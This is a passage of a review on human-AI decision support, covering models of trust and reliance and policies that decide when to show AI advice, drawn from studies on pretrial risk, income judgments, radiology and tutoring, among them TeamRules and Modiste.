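The result also falls short of complementarity, since the two-model system alone was right 7.5 percentage points more often than the person using it. Because the system's advice was far more accurate overall than the standard model's, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from preserving trust. A single model trained to 82% accuracy would have been a fairer comparison.

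### Trust that changes with experience

A doctor who has just followed a bad recommendation may treat the next one differently. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, capture such changes with a hidden Markov model. It assumes that a person is always in one of a few trust states, which the system cannot observe and must infer from behavior. The model has three parts:

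- starting trust: P(z₁ | x₁, o)
- change in trust: P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, xₜ, eₜ₋₁)
- response to advice: P(accept | zₜ, xₜ, eₜ₋₁)

Here zₜ is the trust state at case t, xₜ describes the case and what is at stake, and o is the person's background. The term eₜ₋₁ records whether the AI was right on the previous case and whether the person followed its advice.

Suppose a doctor accepts advice 90% of the time in a high-trust state and 40% of the time in a low-trust state. If the system estimates a 70% chance of high trust, the overall chance of acceptance is 75%. If a bad recommendation cuts the chance of high trust to 40%, the chance of acceptance falls to 60%.

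The researchers fitted the model to data from 245 online workers, who each judged whether 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right on 15 of the 20, and participants learned after each case whether their answer was correct. The version of the model with three trust states fitted best. Removing the previous outcome from the model worsened its predictions more than removing the details of the case.

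After accepting advice, people in the high-trust state were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if the advice was right than if it was wrong. But people in the low-trust state were also more likely to stay there if the advice was right, by 19 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good advice builds trust. The researchers ranked the states by how often people in them followed the AI, and the states may reflect something other than trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids the need to infer trust by having users rate it from 0 to 10 after each case, once they have seen whether they and the AI were right.

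Participants in the income task saw the AI's answer from the start, so "accept" includes cases where they would have given the same answer anyway. This model therefore predicts overall reliance, not how often people accept advice that differs from the answer they would have given alone.

### How well the models predict behavior

In the income task, the hidden Markov model predicted individual choices better than several rivals, including standard machine-learning models and one in which people weigh the expected costs and benefits of accepting advice. Li and colleagues' diabetes study gives more concrete figures. Its model treats advice as a shift in the weights a person gives to the facts about a patient. If the AI recommends "diabetes", the weights move in that direction by an amount that depends on the AI's confidence and on the person:

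new weights = old weights + (AI's confidence) × (person's sensitivity to advice).

The shift changes sign for the opposite recommendation. In the sequential order, the model uses separate shifts for advice that confirms the first answer and advice that contradicts it.

The researchers fitted each person's sensitivity on half of that person's 30 decisions and predicted the rest. In the concurrent order, the model was 80% accurate, compared with 77% for the best standard method. In the sequential order, where every method also had the person's first answer, the figures were 82.5% and 81%. The model's larger advantage was that it lost little accuracy when it had fewer decisions to learn from. When people saw only an explanation and no recommendation, it did slightly worse than ordinary logistic regression.

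These percentages overstate how useful the models are for an advising policy. When the AI agrees with a person's first answer, the person will usually keep it, so the final decision is easy to predict. Disagreements are harder to predict, and the study doesn't report accuracy for them separately. Systems such as TeamRules, which uses an acceptance model to choose when to advise a particular person, depend on predicting these cases correctly.

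### Who benefits from AI help

Without this modeling, a hospital may struggle to identify the doctors who benefit from AI advice. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) compared how accurately 140 radiologists estimated the chance of 15 findings on chest X-rays with and without AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a reduction of 1.4. Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

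Radiologists' unaided skill did not reliably predict how much they gained from AI either. Yu and colleagues found a strong link when they measured skill and benefit on the same films, but it was no longer statistically significant when they measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another. A radiologist who reads some films badly by chance will tend to read them better the second time, with or without AI, so using the same films for both measurements makes weak readers appear to gain more. An advising system that learns from past decisions could overestimate the benefit to less skilled people in the same way.

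The accuracy of the AI's predictions mattered more. More accurate predictions helped radiologists more, while inaccurate ones worsened their performance. This favors deciding case by case whether to show advice.

People's knowledge of their own ability may also matter. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to give the probability that each of 160 people in photographs was over 21. Some participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers measured ability as the share of correct answers without AI, and calibration as

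−|average confidence − average accuracy|.

Someone who is 90% confident on average but right 75% of the time has a calibration score of −0.15, where zero is perfect. Less able people gained more from the AI. Among people of equal ability, a one-standard-deviation rise in calibration increased the benefit by 20%. People with low ability and good calibration gained the most.

Martin (2026), who also co-wrote the photograph study, tested this in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* on 227 radiologists from the same data collection that Yu and colleagues used. He measured each radiologist's traits on patients other than the one whose outcome he was predicting. Ability alone narrowly missed statistical significance as a predictor of benefit (p = 0.052). When the analysis included both ability and calibration, a radiologist one standard deviation less accurate than average gained 0.69 percentage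 points more from AI, and one a standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more.

These effects are large compared with the average gain from AI, which raised accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%, but small compared with the spread of gains across individual readings, which had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The calibration result was also fragile, since it was not significant under a finer measure of calibration or among a group of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu and colleagues' sample. The two traits may help a hospital decide which doctors to train or to offer a tool, but they are too weak as predictors to determine whether a particular doctor should see a particular score.

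Perfect calibration on this measure is not enough to identify which decisions a person is likely to get wrong. A doctor who is 80% confident on every film and right on 80% of them gets a perfect score, but is just as confident on the films they misread as on the others.

### Where the predictions break down

The most obvious difficulty is predicting the decisions of new users. The average model of unaided decisions was right only two-thirds of the time, and fitting the diabetes model to one person took up to 15 of their decisions. A hospital would need even more decisions to estimate a doctor's accuracy on a rare condition. Some systems instead start from the average and adapt to each user as they use the system.

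A model's predictions can also fail because the policy that uses them changes people's behavior. Suppose an AI gives the right recommendation in 15 of 20 cases, and doctors learn to trust it accordingly. A policy then hides four of the wrong recommendations and two of the right ones, so 13 of the 14 that doctors still see are right. The doctors may start to follow the AI more readily, and could accept the remaining wrong recommendation at a higher rate than any in the original data. Unlike a fixed threshold, a model in which trust changes can in principle represent this. People may also respond to what they think an AI is trying to do. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), AI agents that modeled these beliefs worked better with people than agents that did not.

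A person's confidence can be a poor guide to their accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' students solved only 37% of the puzzles alone, yet their average confidence was 3.7 out of 5. Seeing an explanation after the AI's answer raised their confidence without making them more accurate. Miscalibrated confidence can still predict whether someone will accept advice, because people act on how sure they feel. In simulations by Mahmood and colleagues, an AI trained around people's confidence helped them more than one trained around their accuracy, especially when the two diverged. But a system that treats confidence as evidence that the person is right would withhold advice from people who are confident but wrong, and who have the most to gain if they can be persuaded.

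The AI may also influence the confidence that the system measures. People who decide in groups tend to become about as confident as their peers, and stay that way when they later decide alone. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines whether an AI's stated confidence has a similar effect. If it does, a doctor's confidence rating on today's film partly reflects the confidence scores the AI showed yesterday, even if the doctor enters the rating before seeing any advice. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) considers using this influence deliberately. It extends the threshold rule with a model of how self-confidence forms, then explores how much decisions would improve if a system could set people's confidence at will.

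## Policies trained on past decisions and tested on new people

An advising policy can work without tracking a person's trust or asking how confident they are. Noti and Chen's policy for pretrial risk predictions uses the case and the person's first estimate to decide when to show advice. It needs no record of that person's past decisions, so a court could use it with a new judge from the judge's first case. The researchers trained it on earlier participants' predictions and tested it on new participants.

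### Choosing when to show a risk score

Participants read a description of a defendant and estimated the probability that the defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. An algorithm made its own estimate without using the defendant's race or gender. The policy then either showed the algorithm's estimate, so the participant could revise their own, or withheld it, so the participant's first estimate was final.

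With always-on advice, the person has to notice when the algorithm is wrong. Noti and Chen cite several studies in which people did this badly, and their design gives the job to software. The policy is a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. They trained it on 6,250 past predictions for which they knew the person's first estimate, the algorithm's estimate and what the defendant went on to do. From these, it learned to predict which estimate would be more accurate.

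The live experiment had 1,096 participants, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Each made 50 predictions (54,800 in total) under one of five conditions.

| Condition | When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | Never | 0.719 |
| Random advice | On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always-on advice | On every case | 0.770 |
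| Learned policy | When the forest expected it to be more accurate | 0.781 |
| Perfect timing | When it really was more accurate | 0.825 |

The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. Pretrial risk is hard to predict, and a person who answered 50% every time would score 0.75, better than participants did without advice. The learned policy reduced the average squared error from 0.230 with always-on advice to 0.219, a statistically significant drop of about 5%. Random advice did worse than always-on advice, so showing less advice was not enough to produce the gain, which also depended on which cases the policy selected.

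No real policy could reach the perfect-timing score, because perfect timing uses the defendant's actual outcome to decide when to show the advice. Suppose a defendant has a true risk of 30%, the participant estimates 20% and the algorithm estimates 40%. Either estimate has an expected squared error of 0.22. With perfect timing, the participant sees the 40% only if the defendant is going to break the terms. If the participant then adopts it, the expected squared error falls to 0.136. Some of the gap between 0.781 and 0.825 comes from this kind of hindsight, so the gap overstates the room for improvement.

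### What the average score hides

Noti and Chen also used a linear score, which subtracts the size of the error from 1 without squaring it. The learned policy's lead over always-on advice was wider on this score. But a linear score favors low estimates whenever a defendant is more likely than not to keep to the terms. For the defendant with a true risk of 30%, an estimate of 20% has an expected linear score of 0.62, while an estimate of 40% has 0.54. Both estimates have an expected quadratic score of 0.78. The wider lead may therefore partly reflect lower estimates rather than better ones.

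The kinds of errors people made fit this explanation. Under the learned policy, participants less often predicted a violation by someone who would have kept to the terms (a false positive) and more often missed a defendant who went on to break them (a false negative). Both scores weight these errors equally, but a court may not, because a false positive can keep a harmless person in jail and a false negative can release someone who commits a crime. A court that worried mainly about crimes by released defendants might prefer always-on advice despite its lower score.

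People using the policy did about as well as the algorithm alone, which is better than people usually do when advice is always shown. But the algorithm alone did better on one of the two scores, so the experiment does not clearly demonstrate complementarity.

Participants who always saw advice could have matched the algorithm by copying it every time. That would have improved their average, but they would no longer have been able to correct the algorithm with their own better estimates, which made up more than a third of the predictions in the earlier experiment. Noti and Chen report that selective advice helped preserve people's complementary strengths, and that people also responded better to the advice they did see.

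Although the algorithm's estimate did not use race, participants' own estimates could be racially biased. The policy can correct some of this bias because it uses the participant's first estimate. Suppose two defendants have the same record, but a participant puts the risk at 35% for one and 45% for the other because of their race. If past estimates of 45% for that record were usually too high, the policy can show the algorithm's estimate for the second defendant only. The policy cannot correct bias in the recorded outcomes. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, both the algorithm and the policy will be trained on data that overstate that group's risk.

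The forest predicts whether the participant or the algorithm is more accurate, but not how the participant will use the advice. This omission matters less for probability estimates than for yes-or-no decisions, because people can move partway toward the advice, and any move toward a more accurate estimate reduces the expected squared error. Seeing a less accurate estimate can also help. Suppose the true risk is 50%, the participant estimates 45% and the algorithm estimates 60%. The participant is closer, so a policy that compares accuracy would withhold the advice. But a participant who usually moves a third of the way toward the algorithm's estimate would have ended up at 50%.

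The participants were lay workers. Judges may make different mistakes, so a court would have to train the policy on judges' estimates. Judges also have to answer for their decisions, which could change how they use a score.

### Estimating one person's chance of being right

Noti and Chen's policy uses the same model for everyone, while the system in *Who Should I Trust* builds a separate model of each person before advising them. The task in that study was to use five facts about someone, including age, education and weekly working hours, to judge whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

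Each participant first judged 20 people without help. The system fitted a decision tree to these answers and turned it into if-then rules, for example that someone with a degree who works long hours earns more than $50,000. Participants could then edit any rules that did not match how they had decided. For each new case, the system found the ten most similar people in a dataset with known incomes, applied the participant's rules to them and checked which answers were right. The estimated chance that the participant would be right on the new case was the average, over those ten people, of

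w × c + (1 − w) × 0.5.

Here c is 1 if the rules give the right answer for the similar person and 0 if they don't. The weight w is 2/(2 + d), where d measures how different that person is from the new case. Suppose the rules are right about eight of the ten, and all ten are at distance 2, so w is 1/2. The estimated chance is then 65% rather than 80%, because less similar cases move the estimate closer to 50%.

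The researchers used the AI's stated confidence, which was well calibrated, as its chance of being right. They did not use people's confidence this way because it was not significantly related to their accuracy in a small preliminary study.

The method was tested on 30 people who judged another 20 cases without AI. The edited rules predicted 80.7% of these decisions and the unedited rules 77.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the editing step may not be worth the effort. Estimated and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.48. On cases where only the person or only the AI was right, choosing whichever had the higher estimated chance of being correct picked the right one 76.4% of the time. A simpler rule, choosing the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%, did so 66.7% of the time.

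The researchers then tried three ways of using these estimates:

- **Direct Display** shows the person's chance and the AI's chance next to the recommendation.
- **Adaptive Workflow** asks for the person's answer before showing the recommendation if the person is more likely to be right. Otherwise it shows the recommendation immediately.
- **Adaptive Recommendation** withholds the recommendation if the person is more likely to be right, but still shows an explanation of how the facts influenced the AI. Otherwise it shows both.

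The main experiment tested these designs against no AI help and against a standard display of the AI's recommendation and confidence. It had 289 valid participants, with 56 to 59 in each group. Each participant judged 20 cases in the final stage, and the AI was right on 70% of them.

| Condition | Accuracy | p-value for the difference from the standard display |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 72.1% | – |
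| Standard display | 72.0% | – |
| Direct Display | 75.8% | 0.078 |
| Adaptive Workflow | 76.7% | 0.027 |
| Adaptive Recommendation | 75.4% | 0.078 |

On average, all three designs did better than people alone and the AI alone, as complementarity requires. The best design added about one correct answer in 20 compared with the standard display, and it was the only one to reach statistical significance (p < 0.05).

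The improvement came mainly from cases where the AI was wrong. Participants agreed with its wrong recommendations less often under Adaptive Workflow and Adaptive Recommendation than with the standard display. When the AI was right, agreement did not differ significantly. Those cases left less room for improvement, since people with no AI help already got about 80% of them right.

The system compared the participant's and the AI's estimated chances of being right, so it sometimes withheld a correct recommendation because the participant's chance was higher. In these cases, participants did significantly worse under Adaptive Recommendation than under the other two designs, both of which let them see the correct answer.

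About a quarter of the participants in the Direct Display group, which showed people their estimated chances, said they ignored the numbers, and some doubted that a system could know their abilities. Adaptive Workflow avoids this problem by changing the order of the steps without asking anyone to interpret a probability, but participants found it more complex than the standard display.

The experiment does not show how much of Adaptive Workflow's success came from predicting who was more likely to be right, because it had no group that always answered first and none in which the system chose the order at random. Answering first can itself make people think harder, and just over half of the participants in the Adaptive Workflow group described such an effect. Requiring everyone to answer before seeing the recommendation might have worked equally well, without the 20 practice cases or the rule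 editing.

### Training the advice along with the policy

Both of these systems start with a finished AI model and choose how to use its output. TeamRules, the method that Wolczynski and colleagues developed, trains the model for a particular person and also predicts whether that person will accept its advice. It uses the sequential order. When the advice contradicts the person's first answer, the expected loss is

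q × (loss if the advice is final) + (1 − q) × (loss if the first answer is final) + α.

Here q is the predicted chance that the person accepts the advice, and α is the loss from dealing with one disagreement, in the same units as decision errors. When the system withholds advice, the expected loss is that of the first answer.

For a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of error cost 1, this gives the same rule as the earlier X-ray example, with α as the time penalty. The system should show advice that is right with probability p only if

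q × (2p − 1) > α.

With α at 0.1, advice that is 80% likely to be right is worth showing only to someone with more than a one-in-six chance of accepting it.

TeamRules uses the same objective to build the advice. Its model is a set of if-then rules, each recommending yes or no for the cases it covers. The confidence it shows with a recommendation is the share of training cases on which the rule was right. Training starts with no rules, so the person decides everything alone. The algorithm then repeatedly adds, removes or replaces a rule, and generally keeps changes that reduce the total expected loss. Early in training it also keeps some changes that increase the loss, to avoid settling too soon on a mediocre set.

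Because people tend to accept more confident advice, this training favors rules that are accurate and persuasive where the person needs help. The model can perform poorly on cases the person handles well, since the system does not have to show its advice there.

An earlier paper, *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022), described a simpler version that gave advice only if the predicted chance of acceptance was at least 50%. This rule would withhold advice that was 95% likely to be right from someone with a 45% chance of accepting it, although showing the advice would prevent about 0.4 errors on average. The early version also assumed that acceptance did not depend on the AI's confidence. If so, the expected loss from rejected advice is the same whatever the model recommends, and the researchers could leave it out of the training objective.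 If people are more likely to accept confident advice, the model affects how often they keep their own wrong answers, so the objective has to include the loss from rejected advice.

### TeamRules with simulated experts

The researchers tested the later version on data about heart disease, loan applications and employees who leave their jobs. The datasets included the outcomes, but the researchers simulated people's decisions, confidence and responses to advice.

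In one set of simulations, a simulated doctor diagnosed heart disease correctly in 60% of patients under 50 and 95% of the rest, or 83% overall. An always-on model made of similar rules was 78% accurate alone, and its advice made the doctor's decisions worse even when disagreements carried no penalty. TeamRules improved the decisions or, where the penalty for disagreements was too high, avoided harm. It also avoided harm in settings where the always-on model was more accurate than the simulated person but still lowered the overall value of the decisions.

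Another simulated doctor was right about 90% of men and 60% of women, but was 97.5% confident about every patient. Women were a small minority of the patients, yet 65% of the advice that contradicted the doctor under TeamRules was about women. The doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept this advice as the always-on model's advice about women, because it came with higher confidence. A version of TeamRules that assumed the doctor would accept all advice was also accurate about women, but the doctor rejected more of its advice.

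The objective can favor advice that is usually wrong. In a third example, a missed case of heart disease counted three times as much as a false alarm, and disagreements carried no penalty. If the doctor sees no disease, advice to diagnose it therefore reduces the expected loss whenever it is more than 25% likely to be right. When TeamRules contradicted this doctor, it was right only 35% of the time, and the doctor made about 18% more errors than without advice. But the doctor missed far fewer cases, so the weighted loss fell by 0.122 per patient. With the always-on model, the doctor made 41% more errors and the weighted loss barely changed.

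These results depend on how the simulated people took advice. They followed a formula based on an earlier study of real behavior, in which acceptance depends on the AI's confidence and the person's own. The researchers chose the formula's settings. TeamRules had to learn each person's habits from examples, and its benefit shrank when the researchers added errors to its predictions of acceptance. But the habits never changed, whereas a real doctor might become wary of an AI that often raises false alarms, or discover that its most confident advice is worth following.

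Before using the method, each expert would also have to work through practice cases with an ordinary AI while the system recorded their first answers, confidence and responses to advice. Wolczynski and colleagues recommend testing the finished system on more practice cases and not using it if it doesn't improve on the expert alone.

### The evidence against always-on advice

Of these studies, Noti and Chen's experiment gives the strongest evidence that withholding advice can improve decisions. It was large and used live participants, and its random-advice condition separated the effect of choosing the right cases from the effect of showing less advice. It also compared selective advice with always showing advice, which had already raised the score from 0.719 to 0.770.

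The standard display in *Who Should I Trust* was easier to improve on, since people did no better with it than without AI. The most successful design there showed the recommendation on every case and varied only when it appeared. The design that withheld some recommendations had a smaller and less certain advantage. These results support adapting help to the person more strongly than they support withholding it.

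TeamRules had the clearest advantage over always-on advice, but only with simulated people. Wolczynski and colleagues also compared it with their own rule-based system, which they call an enhanced version of Noti and Chen's approach. That system ignores both whether people will accept advice and the cost of disagreements, but it was judged on a measure that counts those costs. Its weaker results show that the two factors can matter, but not that TeamRules would have outperformed the random forest with Noti and Chen's participants.

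The newer policy by Giacchetta and colleagues estimates the effect of advice directly, so it does not need a separate model of acceptance. However, the live studies of it did not include a condition in which advice was always shown. A further analysis of those studies suggests that people followed the model's predictions less when the predictions appeared automatically than when people requested them. If so, a hospital that trains an acceptance model on advice its doctors requested will overestimate how often they accept advice they did not request.

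## Policies that learn each user's needs during use

Noti and Chen's policy treats every user alike, and TeamRules needs practice cases from each expert before it can start. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that it is unrealistic to obtain records of how a new person decides with every available form of help. Their system, Modiste, starts with no data about the user and learns from each of their decisions. It can also choose among several forms of help. For a chest X-ray, it might offer a model's diagnosis, the opinions of senior radiologists, or no help at all.

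### How a contextual bandit learns

Modiste uses a *contextual bandit*, a learning method that picks an action for each case, sees the result of that action only, and improves its choices over time. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to decide when to try a new one and when to stay with the one that has paid best so far. For Modiste, each round has five steps:

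1. A new case arrives, described by a list of numbers x.
2. The policy picks a form of help, a.
3. The person makes a decision with that help.
4. The system learns the true answer and records a loss of 1 for an error or 0 for a correct decision.
5. It updates its estimate of how often this person errs with that form of help on similar cases.

Let r_a(x) be the chance that the person errs on case x with help a. The best policy picks the form of help with the lowest r_a(x). If the only choices are showing and withholding advice, the policy shows it whenever the error rate without advice, r0(x), exceeds the error rate with it, r1(x), but with both rates estimated for one person.

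The system cannot observe what the person would have decided with a different form of help. If it always picked the form with the best record so far, a couple of unlucky errors could stop it from ever showing advice again. It therefore has to explore by sometimes choosing a form of help that does not look best.

### The linear version

One version of Modiste uses an existing algorithm called LinUCB. It assumes that a person's chance of error is a weighted sum of the numbers describing the case, with separate weights θ_a for each form of help. For each form, the system stores a matrix A_a, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector b_a, which starts at zero. After a round with help a and loss ℓ, it updates them:

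A_a ← A_a + x xᵀ

b_a ← b_a + ℓ x

θ_a = A_a⁻¹ b_a

For the next case, it picks the form of help with the lowest score,

θ_a · x − α √(xᵀ A_a⁻¹ x).

The first term is the estimated chance of error. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large when the system has rarely tried this form of help on similar cases. The constant α scales the bonus, and Bhatt and colleagues set it to 1 in their live study.

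If x records only the topic of a question, the formulas reduce to counting. After n questions on a topic with one form of help, k of them answered wrongly, that form's score is k/(n + 1) − 1/√(n + 1). Suppose Ana is good at math and has access to a language model that is bad at it. Her first six math questions might go like this:

| Question | Score for no help | Score for the model's answer | Choice | Ana's answer |
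|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | No help (tie) | Right |
| 2 | −0.71 | −1.00 | Model's answer | Wrong |
| 3 | −0.71 | −0.21 | No help | Right |
| 4 | −0.58 | −0.21 | No help | Wrong |
| 5 | −0.25 | −0.21 | No help | Wrong |
| 6 | −0.05 | −0.21 | Model's answer | Wrong |

On question 2, the system shows the model's answer only because it has not yet tried this. On question 6, it shows the model's answer again because Ana has just made two errors alone. She makes another error, which raises the model's score to 0.09, so she will work alone on question 7. None of this affects biology questions, where both scores are still −1.

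### The nearest-neighbor version

The other version looks up similar past cases instead of fitting a formula. It chooses the form of help at random for the first 25 rounds. For each later case, it finds the eight most similar past cases and calculates how often the person erred on them with each form of help. 90% of the time, it picks the form with the lowest error rate, and the other 10% it chooses at random. If none of the eight cases used a particular form, the system keeps its earlier estimate of that form's error rate, which starts at 50%.

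The researchers measured similarity by using neural networks to place each image or question on a two-dimensional map, where similar items tend to be close together. Suppose that, of the eight math questions nearest to a new one, Ana answered five alone, with one error, and three with the model's help, with two errors. Her estimated error rates are 20% alone and 67% with help. The policy therefore has her work alone with a probability of 95%, because it chooses the option with the lower estimated error rate 90% of the time and picks between the two at random the other 10%.

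This version can follow irregular patterns that a weighted sum would miss, but it may base a choice on only a few results, as it does here.

### Simulated users

Bhatt and colleagues used two tasks to study when personalization helps. In one, users named the animal in an image with no help, with a model's label, or with a summary of other people's labels. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions on four school subjects, alone or with a language model's answer. The researchers first measured how often 20 people erred with each form of help, then simulated users with similar error rates.

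The table shows excess loss, which is a user's error rate minus the lowest rate any policy could achieve for that user. An excess loss of 0.08 means eight avoidable errors per 100 decisions. The researchers measured it over the last 10 of 100 decisions.

| Policy | Images, one form always best | Images, best form varies | Questions, one form always best | Questions, best form varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
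| Never help | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Always show the model's answer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Always show other people's labels | 0.23 | 0.27 | – | – |
| Majority vote of policies learned for ten users | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Modiste, linear | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Modiste, nearest-neighbor | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A third type of user did about equally well with every form of help. All the policies had an excess loss of 0.01 or less for these users, so personalization could improve little.

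When the best form of help varied by topic, the nearest-neighbor version did significantly better than the other policies. It also had the lowest loss for users for whom one form was always best, but that difference was not statistically significant. That form differed among these users, so a policy such as always showing the model's answer worked well for some and badly for others. The linear version did worse than the majority vote on images where the best form varied, probably because a weighted sum described the users' errors poorly.

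The simulated users had fixed error rates, as the bandit assumes. Real people may learn from the help or become tired of it.

### The study of 80 people

The live study had 30 participants in the image task, in six groups of five, and 50 in the question task, in five groups of ten. Each person labeled 100 images or answered 60 questions. After each one, they learned whether their answer was right and whether any help they had seen was right.

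The researchers designed the image task so that no single form of help was enough. They distorted the images of every animal except birds so that people could not identify them unaided. The model's label was always right for deer and cats and always wrong for the rest. Other people's labels were useful only for horses and frogs. The group using the nearest-neighbor version made significantly fewer errors than every other group (p < 0.001 in each comparison).

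Each group's result came from 50 decisions, the last 10 made by each of five people. The advantage was large enough to be credible despite the small sample, but it is weak evidence for personalizing help. The best form of help depended mainly on the animal, so the same policy would have suited nearly everyone. The experiment shows that a bandit can learn such a policy from one person's decisions, starting with no data.

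The question task left more room for personal differences, since someone might know biology but not computer science. Both versions of Modiste did better than no help (p < 0.01), but neither did better than always showing the language model's answer. Most participants were better off with the model. Results varied less between people under Modiste, especially with the nearest-neighbor version.

Participants saw whether each of the model's answers was right, so they could also learn for themselves when to ignore it. One described checking its math and relying on it heavily for everything else. Hiding the math answers would do little to help someone like that. Most of the experiments that Berger and colleagues reexamined didn't give this feedback, so always showing advice was probably a stronger baseline here than in those experiments.

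The language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, dates from 2022. It was right on 87% to 91% of the questions in biology, foreign policy and computer science, but on only 29% in elementary math, where the researchers had deliberately lowered its accuracy. One of today's far stronger models would probably answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so the best policy for almost everyone would be to show every answer. Modiste could at best match that policy, and would do worse while still exploring. Personalization might still help on harder questions, where current models make mistakes and people know different things, but the study did not test this.

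### The cost of exploring

While a policy explores, some people get worse help than the system could have given them. Suppose a user gets 40% of questions wrong alone and 20% wrong with the model. During the nearest-neighbor version's 25 random rounds, the user works alone on about half of the questions and makes 2.5 more errors than with always-on advice. In a session of 60 questions, the error rate on the remaining 35 would have to be 7 percentage points lower than with always-on advice to make up for those errors. Bhatt and colleagues' main results leave out these early errors because they cover only the last 10 decisions.

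A policy that learns during use can make mistakes that lose a quiz user a few points but harm a hospital patient. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) avoided this problem by using recorded decisions from three earlier studies. Its bandit takes in the case and the opinions of the person and the AI, estimates the best answer, and indicates which opinions to trust. Following its estimates would have earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original participants earned, but the study did not test whether people would follow them.

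### Waiting for the answer

A bandit algorithm also needs quick feedback on whether each decision was right. Modiste's users got the answer immediately, but a hospital may wait days to confirm pneumonia, and a court may wait months to learn whether a released defendant returns. If the judge detains the defendant, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned. Bhatt and colleagues leave delayed feedback to future work.

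A system can avoid the delay by learning from feedback that arrives sooner. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system that recommends ventilator settings for patients in intensive care. After each adjustment, its bandit learns from the settings the clinician finally accepted. In replays of past cases reviewed by experts, the recommendations became more acceptable and took fewer rounds of discussion to settle. But acceptance reflects the clinician's preference rather than the benefit to the patient, so a system like this could learn to repeat a clinician's bad habits.

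### Too few decisions per person

Even with immediate feedback, one person supplies little data. Sixty questions spread evenly over four topics and two forms of help leave seven or eight questions for each combination. At an error rate of 30%, an estimate from eight decisions has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Distinguishing an error rate of 30% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence takes about 150 decisions with each form of help for each type of case. A busy radiologist could supply that many for common findings, but not for rare ones.

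Adding forms of help makes the problem worse. In another of Bhatt and colleagues' simulations, users had five forms of help for the images. The nearest-neighbor version brought their error rate down to 19% after 50 decisions, 14% after 100 and 11% after 250.

Researchers have tried to make up for the lack of data on a new user with data from other people. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) starts new users from patterns learned in earlier cohorts. *Adaptively Grouped Contextual Bandits for Heterogeneous Human-AI Decision Making* pools data from people with similar backgrounds doing similar tasks, to learn how many candidate answers to show them. Both depend on a new user resembling earlier ones. Another option is to reduce how much the system has to learn. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*,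 used a bandit to tune how much freedom of choice their system leaves people. Similar settings produce similar results, so the bandit can also use each trial to estimate the results of nearby settings.

### One million students

More data does not guarantee that personalization will help. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) studied an online tutoring system run by the CK-12 Foundation, an American nonprofit. When a student answers a science question incorrectly, the system can show a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key words or other help, or it can just ask the student to try again.

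For several months, the system chose help at random. The researchers used records from this period to learn which help worked best on average for each question, then gave it to every student who got that question wrong. In a live test covering 166,000 practice sessions, this policy did better than random help in all six courses. In biology, the share of correct second attempts rose from 58.5% to 68.3%. On recorded biology data, choosing help separately for each question achieved 67.3%, compared with 61.5% for always showing a paragraph.

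The researchers then asked whether a contextual policy could do better by also using 20 facts about the student and the session, such as estimated ability, response time and past use of help. For each of about 7,500 alternative hints and other forms of help, they used the records to compare two policies. One gave every student the help that was best on average for that question. The other switched a student to the alternative if a model predicted that the student would benefit. The second policy did significantly better for only four of the alternatives, three on second attempts and one on estimated ability.

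Some forms of help affected students differently, but personalization improves results only if no single choice is best for all students. For example, if a hint raises the success rate of weaker students by 20 percentage points and that of stronger students by 5, the system should show it to both groups.

This test could have missed small benefits, since each form of help had far fewer records than the study as a whole. Most of the questions also tested recall, and experts had written all the help. AI advice is sometimes wrong, so it is more likely to help one person and mislead another. Even so, a hospital should first find the policy that works best across all its doctors, then test whether a personalized policy beats it. Beating always-on advice is too easy a test if a better shared policy is available.

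### Adapting to overreliance

A system can personalize with less data if it estimates a single trait. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues used the tendency to follow wrong advice as that trait. Their earlier paper, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), had found that this tendency was stable within a session but only weakly related to personality.

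Participants had 20 minutes to treat as many fictional aliens as possible, choosing each medicine by solving a logic puzzle. The researchers measured overreliance with probe questions that came with deliberately wrong advice. In a first experiment with 147 people, they could predict from responses to two probes who was in the more overreliant half with 92% accuracy. Adding response times and personality scores did not improve the prediction.

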